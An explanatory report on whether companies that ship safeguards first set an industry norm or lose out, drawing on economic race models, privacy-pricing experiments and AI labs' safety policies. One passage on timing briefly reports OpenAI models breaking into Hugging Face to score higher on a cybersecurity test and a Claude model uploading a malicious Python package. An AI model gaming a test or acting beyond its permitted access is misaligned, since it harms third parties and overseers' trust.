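# When one company ships safeguards first: do rivals copy them or profit from leaving them out?

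## The question and what would count as an answer

Technology companies sometimes add a protection to a product before any law requires it and before competing products have it. A phone maker might warn people that a stranger's tracking device is travelling with them, or a chatbot company might turn away users under 18. A safeguard is a feature, default or rule that limits harm from a product but leaves its maker with less money, fewer users or fewer functions to offer. The definition includes this loss because rivals would have little reason to leave out a protection that took nothing from them. The first mover is the first major company in a market to ship a given safeguard, whether or not it was first to sell the product.

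Predictions differ on what happens to a company that ships safeguards first. It may set a standard that competitors have to meet, because customers and regulators start asking why the others do less, or it may lose users to competitors that spend less on safeguards. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude AI models, has written about both possibilities. In February, looking back on the safety policy it first published in 2023, it described its hope of a "race to the top", in which one company's rules would encourage others to adopt similar ones. Yet the current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, expresses the opposite fear, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Also in July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared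 the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. The comparison assumes that the careful company loses, which is what the two predictions disagree about.

Either prediction could be right, depending on the market. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if buyers can tell how safe a product is, and care, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it, and the careful company may recover its costs. If buyers cannot tell, companies have a reason to spend too little on safety. A product may also have externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than the buyer and seller. For example, a doorbell camera might film the garden next door and reduce the neighbour's privacy. Askell and colleagues cite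 a real case, Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. The more of the harm that falls on outsiders, the less a company can count on its customers to pay for preventing it.

### Four outcomes and how to recognise them

| Outcome | Meaning | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Industry norm | Most major rivals ship an equivalent safeguard although no law makes them | Count the major rivals that have an equivalent, and the months each one took |
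| Competitive disadvantage | The first mover loses users, revenue or position because rivals lack the safeguard | Compare its users and revenue before and after the launch with those of similar companies that changed nothing |
| Regulatory baseline | A law, regulator or court requires the safeguard of the whole market | Read the statute, order or judgment: whom it binds, from what date, and to do what |
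| Withdrawal | The first mover removes the safeguard or weakens it | Compare the product or policy before and after, and check what reason the company gave |

Anyone who applies the first test has to decide what counts as an equivalent safeguard. That depends largely on defaults, the settings that apply unless the user changes them. A running app might, for example, hide every runner's route until the runner chooses to share it. A rival that only offered a "hide my route" button in its menus would have copied the function but dropped most of the protection, because many people never open the menus.

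This kind of slippage has happened in child safety. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, a study for the London School of Economics (LSE) and the children's rights group 5Rights, counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, including 63 changes to defaults and 37 optional tools. A follow-up covered 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), the four big companies had by then shifted towards tools such as parental controls, for which Wood had already found evidence of low use. A count of "child safety features" would miss this shift and would not show whether children came to less harm. According to *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, the main difference between the two studies is that the first counted changes,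 while the second asked whether children were safer.

Gatekeepers can distort the count in the other direction. A gatekeeper is a company whose store, console or operating system other companies must go through to reach users. For example, a car maker might allow a music app on its dashboard screens only if the app falls silent in reverse gear. If forty companies change their apps to comply, they are obeying the car maker's rule rather than copying a rival. The rivals to count are the other car makers or, in the case of Apple's tracking prompt, the other phone platforms.

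The second test depends mainly on diversion, the movement of users from a service that adds a safeguard to one that lacks it. Suppose a dating app starts requiring identity documents and loses 100,000 users, of whom 60,000 join a competitor that asks for nothing. Diversion is 60,000. The other 40,000 may have given up on dating apps, which hurts the first app just as much but doesn't benefit the competitor. The split also matters for harm, because the 60,000 now have less protection than before.

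Share prices are a poor way to answer this question. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. But a share price on one day reflects everything investors expect of a company, so we cannot tell from it how many customers will leave for a faster competitor during a delay that runs into January. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, noted that Anthropic also wanted other developers to slow down, but left open whether any would.

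One case can pass through several of the four outcomes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied safeguards to what its models could do. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which looks like an industry norm. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, whereas Meta took 17 months. *Don't rely on a race to the top* uses Meta's lag to argue that competitive pressure alone will not bring every developer up to a safe level. California and New York then began to require leading developers to publish such frameworks. This set a regulatory baseline for publishing a framework but not for promising to pause, which was the most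 demanding part of Anthropic's policy.

Then, in February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presented this as part of a wider loosening under competition. The change does not prove that safeguards had already put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. The company reported that it had introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost, and it acknowledged in the policy that the situation in which careless developers set the pace "has not yet arisen". It also gave reasons other than rivalry, including ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation. To the extent that competition drove the change, Anthropic was responding to a loss it expected.

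### Obstacles to inference

The cases people remember are a biased sample. Suppose 100 companies each ship a safeguard and 20 of them lose users, and journalists write about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80, because a company that loses users for being cautious makes a good story. Someone who read all 20 articles would find that three quarters of first movers lost users, when the true figure is one in five. The bias could as easily favour success stories, which companies like to publicise. Researchers who ask companies directly have a similar problem. Wood wrote to 50 companies about their child safety changes, and only eight answered, all partially.

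Timing also makes the evidence hard to interpret, because companies often add safeguards after a scandal or a lawsuit. Users who leave in the following months may be reacting to the scandal rather than the safeguard, and rivals that add the same protection may be responding to the same event. In 2026, two AI companies had incidents that could prompt new safeguards. OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and Axios reported that chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Gangwar recounts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. If two companies both slow down after incidents like these, the order in which they do so is weak evidence that one copied the other.

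Rivals may also be following a regulator. Wood's count of changes peaked at 42 in 2021, the year Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of binding rules on children's data, took effect. The matching dates don't show that the code caused the peak, but Wood also observes that many companies act while a law is still in progress, sometimes to make the case for self-regulation and sometimes to shape the coming rules. A safeguard that spreads a year before a law takes effect can therefore look voluntary when it was not, and the date to check is when companies first expected the law.

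Meta's safety framework shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is following a rival or responding to governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, records that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. It also came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 developers, including Meta, promised to publish such frameworks. Meta may have been following both Anthropic and the governments at the summit, since the governments may have taken the idea from Anthropic. A first mover can shape a whole market through the law even if no rival chooses to copy it.

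The best remedy for these problems is a natural experiment, a real event that changes conditions for one group but not for a comparable one. For example, a court in one country might order a photo app to switch off face recognition, while the app stays the same in the country next door. Researchers can then estimate the safeguard's effect on use by subtracting the change in use in the second country from the change in the first. This works only if use would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, and such events are rare for safeguards that a company launches everywhere on the same day.

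### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can show that a careful company must lose under certain conditions, for instance if speed wins the market and buyers cannot see the danger, but not that those conditions hold in a real market. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see a product with or without the safeguard, so they know what caused any difference in choices. They know less about whether people would choose the same way with their own money and all their friends on the rival service. Market data record what actual customers did, but explaining why requires a comparison group. Case histories establish the order of events and sometimes the motives behind them, but even a large number of them cannot give a reliable rate of success.

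Company documents deserve more suspicion than they usually get. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for securing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

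Those zeros are ambiguous, because a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how, for good security reasons, would get the same score as one that does nothing. A high score doesn't show that the promise led to the work, since the company might have done it anyway. Disclosures can therefore establish what a company announced and when, which is useful for counting followers, but they are poor evidence of why it acted.

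The *International AI Safety Report* is the most authoritative source for the claim that caution reduces a company's market share. Bengio and colleagues write that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They count this among the market failures that make AI hard to govern. Their two sources for the point about market share are a 2020 game-theory model by The Anh Han and colleagues and the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues. Neither measures a developer's sales or users before and after a delay.

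The argument made by Askell and colleagues assumes that the first company to sell a new technology gains an advantage. They acknowledge that this advantage may not exist in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules. They present their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios and make no predictions. Expert opinion leans toward their argument but adds no measurements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one anonymous participant expected market forces to push firms into releasing models that they privately believed would do outsized harm. This competitive pressure is plausible, but its size in any actual market remains unknown.

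The evidence for the optimistic prediction is no better. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited. Outsiders have seldom checked whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, because most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there is no standard external audit. Earlier voluntary commitments had a mixed record. Laws in places such as California and South Korea now require some of these practices, but Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess the laws' effects in detail.

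## Economic models of when rivals copy a safeguard

When a competitor ships a safeguard, a company has to weigh what it would lose by copying it against what it would lose by going without. Economists have modelled the parts of this decision separately, often for products such as cars or fruit rather than software. Their predictions range from companies fully disclosing quality to companies racing with no precautions, depending on what buyers can see, who suffers the harm and how much a company gains by being early.

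### Buyers who can see the safeguard

Safeguards have the best prospects when sellers can prove they have them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why using the example of a box of apples. Buyers know only that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, while the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors.

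Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman tells everything. By this logic, once one phone maker advertises a warning about hidden trackers, buyers will assume that other phones lack the warning if their makers don't mention it.

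Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and buyers can notice when information is missing. People who have never heard of tracker warnings will not notice that an advert fails to mention them. A first mover may change this just by making the protection known, which would put pressure on rivals that had not mentioned it.

Somebody must also be able to check the claim. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a seller can guarantee in writing, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Similarly, a company's promise to delete location history after 30 days is easier to check than its claim that a chatbot is safe. When buyers cannot check quality but can see a failure, Grossman proposes a warranty instead. A car seller who refuses to cover breakdowns reveals his doubts about the car. Warranties help less with software, because someone whose data has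 leaked often cannot tell which company leaked it.

Even with perfect disclosure, buyers learn only which products have the safeguard. Rivals have a reason to copy it if enough buyers will pay more for it or switch products to get it, and how many will do so has to be measured through experiments and market data.

### Buyers who cannot see it, and harm to other people

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes the opposite case. Grossman explains that if buyers cannot learn a seller's quality, everything sells at the same price, and sellers of poor goods have good reason to keep quiet. Milgrom adds that owners of good cars keep them when the going price is too low.

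The same thing could happen to home cameras. Suppose a secure camera costs $85 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $50 and is worth $60. If half the cameras on sale are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $80, the average of the two values. Makers of secure cameras then lose at least $5 on each sale and leave the market. Only insecure cameras remain, even though buyers would have paid up to $100 for a camera they knew was secure.

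AI products fit this description fairly well. Askell and colleagues compare them to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect, and note that even the developers of neural networks struggle to predict failures. Customers could wait to see which products fail, but that is a bad way to learn about irreversible failures.

Better information does not solve the problem of externalities, where the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A court might know that its software for predicting reoffending is biased and still choose it because it costs less, since the harm falls on defendants. Similarly, Askell and colleagues argue that a facial recognition company that is not liable for misuse may spend more on preventing it than it gets back. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition for this reason. A safeguard can even put buyers off, since someone who wants to follow a person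 secretly will prefer a tracker that sets off no alert.

### Races in which the winner takes most

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model with no buyers. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

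| Result | Payoff to each team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winning AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

To see why safety falls, consider two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, neither of which knows its own or the other's capability. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins almost 60% of the time and its AI works in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, but it can raise that to 0.45 by making the same cut. The odds are then even again, but both teams are worse off than under total safety. Either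 team can gain by cutting further than the other until safety reaches 0.5. At that point, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the general rule by looking at a very small cut, *ε*. It raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the benefit of the cut is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The cost is therefore *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when benefit and cost are equal, which gives

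*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or total safety if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. Five teams instead of two would push safety down to 0.2 and the chance of disaster up to 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams would restore total safety. Information makes things worse: if both teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks to stay in front.

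The model's results are pessimistic because it assumes a single prize, precautions that always slow development, and no customers who pay for safety. But a browser maker that comes second still has a business, and blocking trackers by default need not delay its next release. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that a rival's position matters, linking unsafe choices to being behind and to how the opponent plays. However, these findings came from exploratory analyses rather than ones planned in advance, the race was short, and the risk fell only on the player who took it.

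Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, industry rules, lawsuits and customers together make companies pay for much of the harm they cause, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept. They do not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that trying to lead may be a poor strategy in some races. They expect all these pressures to be weaker in AI. For instance, plaintiffs cannot recover more than a company owns, so companies give too little weight to the worst disasters.

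Their paper also lists conditions that help companies hold to a shared standard without a law. It helps if they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating and would all suffer badly if nobody did. It also helps if a company that goes first loses little when others don't follow, and if the others gain little by holding back. For a consumer safeguard, these last two conditions depend largely on diversion, meaning how many users would leave for a less careful service. If few would, the first company loses little and its rivals gain little.

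### Launching early or learning from a rival

Delaying a launch can be a safeguard if the company uses the time for testing. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) examine when competition makes companies launch too soon. Their "first mover" is the company that launches its product first, often the less careful one, so this section calls it the "early launcher" to avoid confusion with the company that ships safeguards first.

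The model has two companies and two periods. Each company's product may turn out to be unsafe, and the two risks are related because AI companies build their systems in similar ways. A company that launches in the first period learns whether its product is safe. If it is unsafe, the company withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm. A company that waits can run a beta test, which never flags a safe product as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. An early launcher with a safe product keeps more than half the market when the other company enters.

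Choi and colleagues focus on products that would lose money on average if launched untested, because otherwise even companies that coordinated would launch immediately. They define a race to the bottom as both companies launching in the first period even though they would earn more in total if both waited.

A example with invented numbers shows when this happens. A safe product earns $100m per period for a company that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it $100m, and the chance of being unsafe is 52%. An untested launch therefore loses $4m on average. The example also assumes that beta tests are perfect and that both products turn out safe 35.5% of the time. The companies compete in the second period only if both products are safe, so an early start pays off only in that case.

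- If the early launcher keeps 70% of the market instead of half, its head start is worth 35.5% of $20m, or $7.1m. This exceeds the $4m loss, so each company launches at once whatever the other does.
- If it keeps 60%, the head start is worth about $3.6m, which is not enough for a company launching alone. But if both launch, they split the market and each bears only $2m of the expected loss, so it makes sense to launch if the other one does. Both might wait or both might rush. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush to a fear of missing out.
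- If it keeps 55%, the head start is worth about $1.8m and both wait.

In this setting, a race is more likely when the companies' products are more similar. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so each company expects to face a competitor later and wants a head start now.

Companies can also wait too long to launch when beta tests are poor and their products are very similar. A rival's launch is then the best available test of a company's own product, so each would like the other to go first. Sometimes neither launches, or only one does, even though they would earn more in total if both did. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from rushing to waiting. In the version of the model where liability equals profit and both periods count equally, no company launches an untested product once that chance passes about 73%, with or without competition.

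Counting followers is complicated because a company that holds back after a competitor announces a delay may have adopted the competitor's caution, or it may be waiting for someone else to discover the problems. Outsiders can't tell which, at least until a third company launches.

The first policy Choi and colleagues discuss is liability. If a company receives a third of the total benefit from a safe product and its customers receive the rest, it should pay for a third of the harm from an unsafe one. This would give a monopolist the right incentive to wait, but two competitors might still race for the larger market share. They therefore also suggest shrinking the early launcher's advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they see a case for direct regulation. Their model omits how much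 companies spend on making a product safer, which they acknowledge as a gap, and it treats the two companies as identical.

### When a catastrophe would hit every company

In two other models from 2026, companies have a further reason to care about each other's caution. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides a fixed budget between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and they can win only by taking part.

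In the model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a single company's restraint. Gan's model holds safety spending fixed and lets each company choose how much of its computing power goes into research. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, and much of the benefit of a common rule is lost. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding all three would stretch this to 69 months. Gan took the 18-month figure from a forecasting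 group's scenario and tuned the model to match it. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on other assumed figures, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A rival can copy one safeguard fully and still compete just as hard in another harmful way.

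In both models, one company's catastrophe destroys what the others were racing for, so each has a stake in the others' safety. But in the model by Choi and colleagues, each company bears only the losses from its own product's failures. Most consumer safeguards are closer to this second case. A tracker maker loses little when someone uses a rival's tracker to stalk a victim, unless the public comes to distrust all trackers. The finding that one company's caution encourages others to be cautious may not apply to stalking alerts or age limits.

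### Why a careful company might want a law

Antitrust economics offers a self-interested reason for a company to support safety rules. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant company and many small ones. When the small companies' costs rise, they sell less and the market price goes up. The dominant company can then charge more or win more of the market. It profits as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

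Raising rivals' costs is safer than cutting prices to drive them out, which loses money at first and may never work. It can raise profits immediately, even if every rival survives. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a compulsory product standard, which can shut competitors out at almost no cost to the company behind it. An app that already checks its users' ages would spend little more under a law requiring age checks, while every competitor without them would have to start paying for them. The advantage is greater if the law requires the method the app already uses.

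Salop and Scheffman studied competition and prices and did not count the injuries that a safety standard might prevent. A law can serve the interests of the company that lobbies for it and still be worth having. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company burdened by its own safeguards and a company hoping to burden its rivals would ask for the same law, so public support for regulation, including from AI companies, does not reveal a company's motive.

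### A worked example

The following example is invented. One video app has stopped strangers from messaging teenagers, and a rival app is deciding whether to do the same. It copies the safeguard if

*g* + *pL* > *c* + *d*.

Here *g* is the revenue the rival gains from people who want the protection, such as parents. *L* is the penalty it would avoid by copying, and *p* is the chance of that penalty. On the other side, *c* is the cost of building and running the safeguard, and *d* is the revenue lost from users who dislike it. Hidden quality and externalities keep *g* small, and a race for users makes *d* large.

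Suppose that, per month, *g* is $0.4m, *c* is $1m and *d* is $2m, and that there is no penalty. Copying brings in $0.4m and costs $3m, so the rival does not copy. If going without the safeguard also carries a 5% chance each month of a $60m penalty, copying avoids an average loss of $3m a month. The benefit of copying rises to $3.4m, which exceeds the $3m cost, so the rival copies.

The result depends on whether the 5% chance of a penalty is monthly or yearly. A 5% chance each month means a 46% chance of at least one penalty within a year, which would take a very active regulator. At 5% a year, avoiding the penalty would be worth only $0.25m a month, and the rival would still refuse to copy the safeguard.

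A law that binds every company also changes *d*. Suppose $1.5m of the $2m comes from users who would move to apps that still allow the messages, and $0.5m from users who would give up on video apps. If every app has to add the safeguard, the first group has nowhere to move, and *d* falls to $0.5m. The safeguard also stops attracting parents from other apps, so *g* falls to zero in this example. Overall, copying becomes cheaper, so a smaller threat is enough to make rivals copy.

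| Situation | *g* | *pL* | *c* | *d* | Does the rival copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No: 0.4 is less than 3 |
| 5% monthly chance of penalty, other apps unprotected | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes: 3.4 is more than 3 |
| 3% monthly chance, other apps unprotected | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | No: 2.2 is less than 3 |
| 3% monthly chance, all other apps comply | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes: 1.8 is more than 1.5 |

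*All amounts are in millions of dollars a month.*

The threat is the same in the last two rows, but the other apps comply in only one of them. Each company profits most by doing what it expects the rest to do, whether that is obeying the law or ignoring it. So a regulator may increase compliance more by convincing companies that their competitors will comply than by raising the fine somewhat. The law's coverage also matters, because if it misses one popular foreign app, users can still switch to it and part of the $1.5m loss returns.

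## Experiments on whether buyers reward safeguards

In the video-app example, the revenue that a rival could gain from people who want protection (*g*) was an invented number. Researchers have tried to measure demand for protection by letting people choose between products that differ in how well they protect the buyer and, usually, in price. Most of these experiments concern privacy, and the best-known ones seem to contradict each other. Almost half the shoppers who saw privacy ratings in a Pittsburgh experiment bought their batteries from a top-rated shop that charged a little more, but almost nobody in a Berlin experiment would pay an extra euro for a DVD to keep their income private.

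### Paying extra for privacy

For *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) ran the Pittsburgh experiment with local adults, excluding the 12.5% of applicants who saw little privacy risk in online shopping. Participants used a search engine to buy batteries and a vibrator, at about $15 each, with their own credit cards. The researchers paid them $45 and let them keep what they didn't spend. The search results started with the cheapest shop, which had no privacy rating, and prices rose with the ratings. The fourth shop had the highest privacy rating and charged 3–5% more for the batteries and 7–10% more for the vibrator.

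Some participants saw the privacy ratings as rows of green boxes. Others saw the same boxes but were told they measured accessibility for people with impaired vision, and the rest saw no boxes. Among battery buyers, 47.4% of those who saw privacy ratings chose a top-rated shop, compared with 5.6% of those who saw no boxes, according to *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release from INFORMS, which published the final paper. For the vibrator, the shares were 33.3% and 0%. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so the shoppers were responding to the privacy information and not just to the green boxes.

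The groups had only about 20 people each, so two shoppers could change a group's percentage by ten points. Tsai and colleagues replaced nine people who refused to make one or both purchases, which may have removed some of the most privacy-conscious participants. Most shoppers who saw no privacy ratings bought from the first shop on the list, which was also the cheapest, so they may have been saving either money or time.

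Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, let 225 Berlin students buy a DVD from either of two branches of an online shop. Both branches required a name, a postal address and an email address. The "Frankfurt" branch also required a date of birth and monthly income, while the "Cologne" branch also required a year of birth and a favourite colour. When Frankfurt was €1 cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When prices were equal, 15 chose Frankfurt and 17 chose Cologne.

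The even split is harder to explain than the preference for a discount. Three quarters of the students said they had a very strong interest in data protection. When prices were equal, all 13 Frankfurt customers who clearly rated the shop's privacy practices were dissatisfied with them, although they could have avoided those practices at no extra cost. But the sample was only 32 buyers, and a larger follow-up had a different result.

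In the follow-up, Preibusch and two other economists sold cinema tickets, first in a Berlin laboratory experiment with 443 participants and then in a field experiment with 139 transactions. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Privacy economics* reports that the seller asking for less data won between 62% and 83% of buyers when prices were equal. If the true figure for the DVD buyers had also been 62%, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that 17 or fewer in a sample of 32 chose the seller asking for less data.

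| Experiment | Protection on offer | Extra price | Buyers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, batteries | Top privacy rating | 3–5% | 47% |
| Tsai and colleagues, vibrator | Top privacy rating | 7–10% | 33% |
| Beresford and colleagues | No question about income or exact birthday | None | 53% |
| Beresford and colleagues | No question about income or exact birthday | €1 | 7% |
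| Cinema tickets | Less data demanded | None | 62–83% |
| Cinema tickets | No phone number required | €0.50 | 29% |
| Cinema tickets | No marketing emails | €0.50 | 9% |

The ticket results suggest that the first company to add a safeguard does much better if it can absorb the cost. If it charges the same as its rival, it may win most of the market, which gives the rival a reason to copy the safeguard. But if it charges 50 cents more, most buyers go to the rival.

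### Visibility, price and effort

The Pittsburgh ratings appeared next to the prices and summarized a whole privacy policy in a few boxes. In Berlin, buyers had to compare two order forms to notice the difference. They probably did notice, since when prices were equal, Cologne customers were more satisfied with their shop's privacy practices. But they answered that question after buying, when the questionnaire itself may have drawn their attention to privacy.

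Each experiment gives good evidence about the one thing its researchers varied. Tsai and colleagues varied the information buyers saw and showed that visible ratings change purchases, while Beresford and colleagues varied the price and showed that one euro outweighed a modest difference in how much data shops requested. Comparing the two experiments is riskier because the people, products and protections all differed. Buyers may care more about a rating that covers whether a shop sells their data than about keeping their birthdays private.

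Many online products are free, so their safeguards take users' time or convenience instead of money. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) examines this through an experiment in which thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose a digital wallet, an app for holding and spending digital currency. The experiment, first published as a working paper in 2017, varied the order in which students saw the wallets. The order affected which wallet they adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. More information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those preferences.

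This result seems to conflict with the Pittsburgh result, where information helped. One possible reason is that the Pittsburgh shoppers got a ready-made ranking, whereas people who read about the trade-offs between wallets still have to work out which to pick. Effort also matters for cookie banners. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with randomised banners, reports that users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. Putting an option behind extra clicks led many users to choose whatever was easier to reach, and many others closed the banner without choosing, which left the decision to the default.

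People also value protection differently depending on whether they already have it. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) found a marked difference between how much money people would accept to disclose private information and how much they would pay to protect information that was otherwise public. An experiment that sells protection may therefore be a poor guide to how users would react if a company took away protection they already had.

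### Experiments with AI assistants

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested privacy choices with real money and 610 online participants. Each participant chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket personalised by an AI system, worth 35 coins (50 coins were worth $1). To use the AI, participants had to share three personal facts. About a third were asked for their gender, age and income range, which might leak to a pricing algorithm that would charge them 30 coins more in a later purchase. Another third were asked for preferences, such as their attitude to risk, which might leak with the same result. The rest were also asked for gender, age and income range, but their possible extra charge came from a lottery instead of a leak, so the researchers could separate a dislike of leaks from a dislike of losing money.

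When participants knew that the chance of the charge was 30%, about half used the AI, whether the charge came from a leak or a lottery. Other participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Among them, 56% of the lottery group used the AI, compared with 42% of those whose preferences might leak and 34% of those whose demographic facts might leak. Vague risks seem to deter people more when the danger is a data leak. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), which reports an online field experiment, similarly attributes the gap between stated and actual privacy choices to uncertainty about risk.

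Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. A computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them. The average bid was close to 15 coins, or 30 US cents. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for data security, and that verified labels may not put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

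The bids only weakly support that conclusion. People in the lottery group, who were paying to avoid a random charge, bid about as much as people facing a leak. Fifteen coins was also the midpoint of the allowed range, so random bidding would have produced the same average. Those who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, although personalisation could never earn them more than 15. The change in bids after participants learned the outcome of the first round is better evidence of a demand for privacy. People whose data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins (six US cents), while people who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs.

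The label may also have attracted users to the AI. In the second round, 80% of those who had bought the label used personalisation, compared with 43% of the others. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups, since people who bid more were more likely to get the label.

People say they would pay much more when no real money is involved. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of AI training. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did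 not know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations, so many of them may not have realised there was a protection to pay for.

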